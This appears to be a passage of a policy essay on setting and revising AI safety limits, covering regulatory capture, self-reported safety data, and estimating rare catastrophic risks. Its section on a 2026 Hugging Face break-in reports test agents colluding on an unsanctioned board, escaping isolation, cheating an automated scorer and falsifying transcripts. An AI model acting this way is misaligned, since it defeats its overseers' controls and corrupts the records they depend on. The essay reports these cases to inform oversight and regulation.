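The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. That commitment dated from the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections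 would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument has merit, because the public faces the combined risk from every company. But each company can use it to justify loosening its own policy, so it is a better argument for a law that binds them all.

An earlier change looks more like drift. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed testing. That may well be true, but a company that relaxes a deadline after missing it should expect outsiders to ask for better evidence.

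Other companies have also moved in different directions. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its framework, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Neither change shows that the industry is becoming stricter or looser.

A company's actions can also differ from what its policy requires. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its unconditional promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was stricter than anything its written policy clearly required, but a company can end a voluntary pause when it likes.

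### Comparators that move

Anthropic's policy now depends partly on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it promises to match or exceed their protections. If close competitors have weak protections, neither promise applies, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment.

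Such a standard rises or falls with the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that it can rise through a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates and customers favour responsible companies and rivals copy their practices. Amodei's main evidence is that other companies became more interested in a practice after recruits told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei is an interested party and accepts that commercial pressure also pushes standards down.

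A limit based on human driving moves too. It tightens automatically when roads get safer, as American roads did up to 2013, and loosens when they get more dangerous. American road deaths rose from 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013 to nearly 1.4 in 2021, so a car that was 20% more dangerous than human drivers in 2013 would have met the limit in 2021 without any improvement.

The new technology can change the comparator. Pharmacists who rely on the agent may lose practice at spotting errors, and once nearly every pharmacy uses it, few pharmacies without it will be left for comparison. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as METR quotes it, compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline gets harder to measure every year. The authority can record the human error rate while many pharmacies still work without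 the agent, and use that figure as a permanent ceiling on the agent's error rate.

### Testing the remedies

The pharmacy company held back its second check because the authority revised the limit every year using the company's own results. Regulators of telephone and power companies had a similar problem with prices. If they cut prices as soon as a company's costs fell, the company had little reason to reduce costs. Many regulators therefore began to set price terms for several years at a time.

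Suppose the authority revises the limit only every five years. If the company adds the check at the start of that period, it earns $1 million a year for five years before it has to pay the extra $1.5 million a year. A dollar five years away is worth about 59 cents today, so each $1 million gain is followed by a cost worth about $0.89 million, and the company goes ahead. But if it added the check in the last year before a revision, it would earn $1 million only once before facing five years of extra costs, so it would wait. The authority can reduce this problem by basing the new limit on the average rate over all five years. If the rate is 5 for four years and 3 for one, the average is 4.6, a limit that the improved agent could meet in most years.

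Basing the limit on the whole industry's results works even better in this example. Suppose ten equally large companies sell pharmacy agents with a rate of 5, and the authority sets the limit 20% above their average, at 6. If one company cuts its rate to 3, the average falls to 4.8 and the limit to 5.76. The improved agent would exceed that limit in fewer than 1% of years, so its maker has no reason to delay the improvement. A study described by the business school IESE (2015) supports this approach. At a company with hundreds of branches, targets worked best when they took into account the performance of employees in similar roles.

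A limit based on the industry average works less well with only two or three companies, because each has a large effect on the average and they could agree to improve slowly. The average can also get worse. If the rates at all ten companies rose from 5 to 8, the limit would rise to 9.6, well above the human rate of 6. The authority therefore needs the fixed human ceiling as well.

Because audits are subject to random error, the authority should leave the ceiling unchanged when a new result falls within a set margin. Two audits that each find around 120 wrong doses in 20 million orders can differ by 30, or 25%, through chance alone. The authority could therefore keep a ceiling of 6 per million orders unless a new audit of human pharmacists finds a rate below 4.5 or above 7.5. It should compare each audit with the one used to set the current ceiling, not with the most recent one. If the human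 rate fell by 5% between audits, consecutive results would never differ by 25%, but the sixth new audit would find a rate of about 4.4 and trigger a change.

This trigger is symmetrical, so chance no longer pushes the ceiling steadily downwards. A legislature may still want stronger evidence before raising the ceiling, since one that is too high injures patients, while one that is too low mainly costs money and delays a useful product. It could require 99% confidence instead of 95% for an increase, which would raise the upper trigger from 7.5 to about 8. The authority could still raise the ceiling if an audit put the true human rate at 9.

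## Who controls the data and the decision?

A fair formula for revising a limit gives the wrong answer if someone has skewed its inputs. The company that makes an AI system usually detects its failures, counts its uses, judges how serious each failure was and writes the analysis. If the law holds the company to a failure rate calculated from those figures, the company has a reason to make the rate look good and many ways to do so without making a false statement.

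### How honest figures can mislead

Suppose 24 wrong doses reach patients in 3 million of the pharmacy agent's orders. The true rate is 8 per million, above the limit of 6. The company then makes five choices, each of which lowers the rate a little further:

| Step | The company's choice | Wrong doses | Orders | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True figures) | | 24 | 3.0 million | 8.0 |
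| Detecting failures | It waits for complaints instead of checking with patients, and misses four errors | 20 | 3.0 million | 6.7 |
| Counting exposure | It includes orders that patients never collected | 20 | 3.2 million | 6.3 |
| Classifying severity | It leaves out doses within 10% of the right one | 17 | 3.2 million | 5.3 |
| Assigning the cause | It blames the pharmacist if one had edited the order | 15 | 3.2 million | 4.7 |
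| Writing the analysis | It drops the first month, when staff were still learning the system | 11 | 3.0 million | 3.7 |

The published rate is less than half the true one, and the agent passes comfortably. Each choice is defensible. For instance, the agent did process the uncollected orders, and a pharmacist who edits an order may well have caused the error. But a company that has already seen the results can keep only the choices that help it. It could also search harder for pharmacists' errors than for the agent's, which would raise the limit.

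### What counts as capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler gave the classic reason to expect this kind of trouble. The state can hand out money and keep competitors out of a market, so industries have reason to seek its help. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that people now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it.

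Carpenter and Moss (2013) set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their definition of capture, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what the public interest required, that the rule or its enforcement departed from it, and that the industry deliberately caused this. Showing that companies like a rule does not prove capture, because the rule may also be a good one.

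The public interest is usually the hardest part to establish. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to establish it is to look at what Congress wrote into the statutes. A measurable standard makes this easier. If the law requires that patients receive no more wrong doses with the agent than without it, an authority that knowingly accepts an incomplete count is departing from the law.

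In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that the evidence no longer supports the old view that powerful companies inevitably buy their regulators. They treat regulatory capture as a matter of degree, so safeguards could reduce it.

### Evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

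| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Their opinions predate any enforcement of rules on general-purpose AI and don't show how often industry influence succeeded.

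A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can always add to. Replacing a standard written in words with a numerical limit makes more of the debate about technical details, where the companies have that same advantage.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others had sent to American agencies about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. The opposite would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone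 let industry capture regulators.

That is reassuring about comments, but the study counted citations, and the pharmacy company's advantage would be order logs that nobody else has. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who particularly valued comments containing data.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, including lobbying and contested readings of existing law, in 100 news articles. They call the situation an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. By Carpenter and Moss's test, a lobbying meeting is evidence of intent and action but not of a change in the rules.

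### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The best-documented example of a company helping to judge its own product is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 with the help of *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees allowed to check on the agency's behalf that a design met its rules.

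In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff describe several things that representatives knew and apparently did not tell the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test.
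- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared extra certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative asked colleagues about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes.
- In 2017 and 2018 a representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a warning that did not work. The warning should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed.

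These omissions resemble the pharmacy company's choices. MCAS received less scrutiny because Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical. The committee's staff accept that not every omission broke the rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to pass on the simulator result.

The representatives also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787.

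The staff call this regulatory capture. Company records show that Boeing wanted to avoid training requirements, which is strong evidence of its intent. But the staff also blame poor communication between FAA offices, which is incompetence rather than capture. The FAA replied that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. It had a point about the longer record, since airline travel became much safer during decades of delegation. But in 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

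Delegation therefore seems workable when the regulator knows enough to recognise what is missing. AI regulators are less able to do this because they have less experience and companies pay specialists far more than regulators do.

### Tesla's and Waymo's crash figures

Companies with self-driving technology choose how to calculate their own safety records. In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla's executives had described FSD as up to ten times safer than human driving. The table compares the senators' account of Tesla's method with Waymo's published studies.

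| Choice | Tesla's FSD figures | Waymo's studies |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes compared | Its own crashes that set off an airbag, against others' crashes that needed a tow truck | The same kind of crash on both sides |
| Comparison group | The average American vehicle, which is much older than the average Tesla | Human drivers in the same cities; the insurance study also used recent models |
| Crashes included | Those with FSD active at impact or in the five seconds before | Those with nobody at the wheel |
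| Details in federal crash records | Withheld as confidential | Mostly public |
| Analysts | Tesla | Waymo's staff, or Waymo with the insurer Swiss Re |

The mismatch between kinds of crash could make a system look safer than human drivers when it isn't. Suppose human drivers have ten tow-away crashes per 10 million miles, four of which set off an airbag. An equally safe system would also have four airbag crashes over that distance. Comparing its four airbag crashes with the humans' ten tow-away crashes would make it look 60% safer.

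A driver may take over when the car does something dangerous and still crash eight seconds later, which Tesla's five-second window would miss. NHTSA's reporting order covers the 30 seconds before a crash. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so Tesla's count may omit some of the worst crashes.

The senators are critics of Tesla and relied largely on a Reuters investigation, but anyone can check the mismatched categories. *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment and that NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter. Reuters also reported that Tesla had shown the inflated figures to European regulators while seeking approval for FSD. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described another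 investigation, which raised new questions about how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

Waymo's method is much better, and outsiders can match its crashes to the reports it files with NHTSA. But Waymo supplies the mileage data, its employees write or help write the studies, and it could stop publishing if the results turned bad. It is also easier for a company to be open when its results are good. Even when a company's work is sound, a regulator setting a binding limit should not rely on that company's goodwill.

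### Other interests can capture a regulator too

Strict safety rules can protect large companies from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even useful rules can have this effect, because established drug companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective more easily than small ones can. The same could happen with pharmacy agents. If every company needed a $2 million audit each year, the audit would cost 2 cents per order for a company with 100 million orders a year and $2 per order for one with a million.

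Other groups may want high barriers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulation that shuts out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would have more to fear from the many professions and industries that AI threatens. For example, a pharmacists' association could press for an error limit that no AI agent could meet. It might sincerely believe that patients need the limit, which would also protect its members' jobs.

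Public alarm can distort decisions in a similar way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to respond to public anxiety may make capture easier, because they turn to the dominant companies for expertise. Alarm can also lead to a ban that the data don't support. Suppose an agent handles 3 million orders a year, its error rate is exactly at the limit of 6 per million, and one in 50 wrong doses that reach patients is fatal. We would expect about one death every three years. Banning the agent after the first death would save nobody if the pharmacies went back to working without it and made errors at the same rate.

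But a single death can reveal a fault that affects every pharmacy. The authority should be able to suspend the agent at once while it investigates, provided the suspension ends after, say, 90 days unless the authority publishes evidence for extending it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Independent audits have the best evidence, which comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less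 likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The pharmacy authority should therefore choose the auditor itself, give it the raw order logs and have a second team recheck a sample. Outside researchers could audit self-driving cars in the same way, using complete crash and mileage records. Order logs are harder to interpret than smoke, so the auditor would need people who understand the system. Von Knebel notes that borrowing staff from companies builds expertise but raises concerns about people moving between regulator and industry.

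A levy on companies could pay for the audits, but its terms matter. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that now cover most of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme. In return the agency agrees to meet deadlines for reviewing drugs, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The fees also brought useful drugs to patients sooner, so industry funding was not necessarily a mistake, but the finding suggests that companies should not negotiate the regulator's working terms. The legislature could instead set a levy of 1 cent an order, which would cost a company with a million orders a year only $10,000.

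Published methods make it easier to catch slanted comparisons, as they did with Tesla's airbag figures, but they cannot reveal crashes the company never recorded. The authority should set the definitions and the method before anyone sees the results. In the pharmacy example, this would have ruled out four of the company's five choices. The fifth was to wait for complaints, and only a search for missed errors can correct for that.

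Penalties for omission work only if the law requires disclosure. The law did not require Boeing to disclose its simulator test, but it did require Cruise to report that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. That is small for a company owned by General Motors, and there is little evidence on whether such penalties deter others. A penalty that grows with the company's sales would be harder to treat as a business cost.

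Employees who report problems can expose what an audit misses. A whistleblower gave Congress Boeing's survey about undue pressure. A 2020 law barred Boeing's managers from interfering with representatives working for the FAA and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. An expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions, which evidently weakens the legal protection.

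Independent investigators have a long record in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write or enforce rules, so it has no past approvals to defend. In September 2019 it criticised the assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a failure like the one on the 737 MAX. Its weakness is that it usually starts work after an accident.

If different people collect the data and set the limit, officials can't adjust the evidence to suit a decision they have already made, but they can still fail to act on it. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. The public did not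 learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019. A law could require the authority to publish any such estimate within days, along with its reasons for letting the system stay in use.

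## What about harms too rare or too severe to count?

The pharmacy authority can use data to set a limit on wrong doses because some reach patients and can be counted. It cannot do the same for a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, because the first event in the data would be the disaster the standard exists to prevent.

Suppose a legislature wants the chance of such a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. If none occurs, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3 divided by the number of years observed, so ten years without a catastrophe support only a limit of 30% per year. Confirming 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without one. Counting millions of harmless tasks instead of years doesn't help much, because one attacker who finds a way past the safeguards may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

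The record would also describe past models, and newer ones may be able to do things those could not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Four models released between August 2024 and February 2026 made 45 attempts between them and never completed it. If the four had been a single system, those failures would have put its success rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. Two models released in April 2026 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and 6 of 10.

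However, the average number of steps completed had already risen from fewer than 2 to as many as 16, although the oldest model had a smaller computing budget. A regulator that counted only completed attacks would have missed this warning.

### Keeping the standard in words

For such harms, a legislature could keep the provisional wording permanently. That wording would forbid a company to release a model with a specified dangerous ability unless the company showed that its safeguards were adequate, much as companies' own capability thresholds do now. The regulator could apply this rule before anyone was hurt. But the threshold might be far too high or too low, and counting harms would not reveal the mistake.

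Caputo and colleagues, who reported on a meeting of experts in Oxford, recommend limits on expected harm for risks that researchers can model, such as cyberattacks. For dangers whose severity is very hard to estimate, such as losing control of an AI system, they would instead describe a set of representative scenarios. The full scenario would define the highest tier of risk, and a partial version of the harm would define a lower one. They would use capability thresholds only when even scenarios were impractical.

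They would also add a safety buffer, so that a model close to a threshold counts as having crossed it. The buffer would be larger where measurements were worse or the danger was greater. The EU's code of practice requires such a buffer, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out when they apply their thresholds.

A capability threshold can still be precise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes stronger safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on the simulated attack is above zero. This rule is meant to stop one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but it doesn't, because a single success always puts the lower end of the proposed type of interval above zero. That may be acceptable, since one success shows that the model has the ability.

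The greater danger is that a test will miss a dangerous capability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Success rates also rise with the computing budget, so the authority has to set both the budget and the number of attempts. For biological weapons, the same study found too little evidence to propose any numerical threshold.

### Multiplying the steps

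The main alternative is to split a catastrophe that has never happened into steps and use them to estimate its probability. An American study of nuclear reactors made this method prominent in 1975, when it estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure from the chances of smaller ones.

Suppose that a catastrophic cyberattack needs three things to happen in the same year:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
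|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past a model's safeguards | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The model completes the break-in | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| The break-in causes a catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.000003 | 0.028 |

The second row is the real 95% interval for a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, and the other rows are invented. Multiplying the low estimates gives about 1 in 330,000 per year, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 36. The high estimates are 5, 19 and 100 times the low ones, so the result is uncertain by a factor of more than 9,000.

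That exaggerates the uncertainty if the three errors are independent, because they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. In that case, combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 200. The legislature's limit of 1 in 10,000 is still within this range, so the model cannot be used to determine whether the system complies.

The errors are probably not independent either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models assume independence, although a model's abilities tend to improve together. That assumption can make a risk estimate badly wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is highly capable and completes each of three steps 90% of the time. Otherwise, it completes each step 1% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 9.9%, so treating the steps as independent gives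 about a 0.1% chance of completing all three. The true chance is about 7.3%, or roughly 75 times higher.

A wide range can still help with a decision. In the table's example, if there is a 10% chance that the highest figure is right, the average risk is at least 1 in 360 per year. A safeguard that halves the first step's probability also halves the total, whatever the other two probabilities are. The regulator can therefore compare safeguards without knowing the absolute risk.

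### What risk models have achieved so far

The most detailed attempt comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each uses the same formula:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

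The researchers first estimated each quantity without AI, using case studies and intelligence on past attacks. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks. For one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised them. To reduce the problem of linked steps, the experts estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded. A language model playing five different experts produced the estimates for all nine scenarios. A simulation then drew values from the resulting ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage.

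In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, expected damage fell, but this reflects the method more than it reflects attackers. It fell partly because the simulated experts had narrowed the uncertainty around the original figures, which lowered the average.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which were wrong, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "moderate risk".

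Cybercrime is relatively easy to measure because it happens every day. Even so, one estimate puts its worldwide cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline of frequent incidents. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the American nuclear regulator successfully uses expert judgement to estimate risks. But nuclear experts can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors.

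AI experts disagree far more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The language models in that study mostly answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but their agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same text.

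No one can check these estimates against outcomes because, as the workshop paper points out, nobody can show that a risk model is accurate until the disasters it is meant to help prevent have happened. Most models also cover only a few scenarios, so they tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator could reasonably use a lower bound to justify requiring more protection, but not to declare a system safe.

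Other researchers avoid probabilities altogether. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies two methods from safety engineering. The first is to map who or what is supposed to control each part of a system and look for ways those controls could become unsafe. The second is to look for danger that builds up gradually through ordinary variations in how people work, without any single failure. Neither method produces a number to compare with a limit, but both could expose weak arguments in a safety case.

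### The break-in at Hugging Face

The remaining approach is to regulate precursor events, as aviation did with engine shutdowns. One such event occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in fell far short of a catastrophe, but it involved many agents evading the limits their developer had set.

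Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on their tests, many of which OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

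OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Of the 533 that were active on it during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A regulator should therefore count this as one event with 700 participants rather than 700 independent failures. Otherwise it might conclude that each agent had a small, steady chance of misbehaving, and miss the importance of contact between them.

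The investigation also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but false logs mislead people too. Companies would have to keep records that agents cannot alter before anyone could trust a count of precursors.

Existing reporting rules would have covered little of this. California's law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the investigators describe none. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether fooling a scorer qualifies. Herbosch has argued that the break-in was reportable in Europe, but many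 duties there apply only to products on the market. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Even a prompt report could have left out how many agents were running, how many found the board, and how many similar tests had ended without trouble.

The public knows much of this because OpenAI gave the investigators access and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any important removal. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so nobody can use it to calculate how often such incidents happen.

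Since then, METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' work, The Decoder reported. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Public databases are a poor substitute because they usually lack the records of an agent's reasoning that investigators need to find a cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The investigators used these records to work out the agents' motive.

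The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may reveal more records and clarify what care a court expects of a developer, but it concerns one company's conduct and could take years.

Even with more complete reports, we could not calculate the probability of a catastrophe. The FAA could relate engine shutdowns to crashes because it knew that losing both engines meant a second shutdown during the diversion. Nobody knows how many break-ins by AI agents would precede a disaster, or whether there would be any warning before a more capable system caused one. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. For now, precursors such as break-ins are more useful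 as reasons to investigate and restrict a system than for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### Should regulators wait for evidence?

If there are no data on catastrophes, requiring evidence before regulating can mean waiting for a catastrophe to happen. Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is biased towards harms that have happened before and are easy to measure. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart. By the arithmetic used above, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight.

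Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. If regulators wait for evidence that only companies hold, a company can delay regulation by withholding it. This is why Casper and colleagues want the first rules to produce evidence.

Others object that costly rules based on speculation may do harm and prevent nothing, and Casper and colleagues quote several people who hold versions of this view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on California's report on frontier AI, argued with 16 co-authors in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

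The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani and other supporters of evidence-based policy have called for more disclosure, testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. They accept that evidence can include theory and forecasts, as it does in economics. They also favour defences that are worthwhile whether or not AI makes attacks more likely, such as fixing insecure software. They recommend agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response, so that people with different views of the future can still agree on a plan.

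The main disagreement is about expensive restrictions against harms that have never occurred. Casper and colleagues have the better argument for the most severe harms, because it may be impossible to meet a high standard of evidence in time to prevent them. Their opponents are right that a regulator should say what evidence would change its mind, because otherwise a restriction based on a mistaken fear could last forever.

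A replacement rule can reflect both points if it revises the capability standard without ever turning it into a permitted rate of catastrophe. For a model that might enable severe cyberattacks, it could read:

> If a model completes the authority's simulated attack in any of 50 attempts, the company may not release it or let it work unsupervised until the authority accepts a safety case. Each month the company must report how many agents it ran, including in internal tests, and every case in which an agent left its permitted environment, used an unauthorised channel or altered its records. An independent investigator must examine any case that affects people or systems outside the company. The authority must review the simulated-attack rule within 90 days of the investigator's findings, and at least once a year. It may tighten or relax the rule on evidence about how an attack could succeed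 or how well safeguards prevent it, but the absence of a catastrophe is not enough reason to relax it.

With 50 attempts, the chance of missing a model that succeeds 5% of the time falls from 60% to about 8%. If a model succeeded by luck, the company would have to explain why release was safe, but the model would not be banned.

The fourth paragraph lets the authority loosen or tighten the standard. If software companies repaired the weaknesses that the simulated attack exploits, the authority could replace the test with a harder one, and some models that now need a safety case would no longer need one. If an investigation showed that agents could defeat a safeguard by working together, the authority could stop accepting safety cases that relied on that safeguard, even if no attack had yet succeeded.
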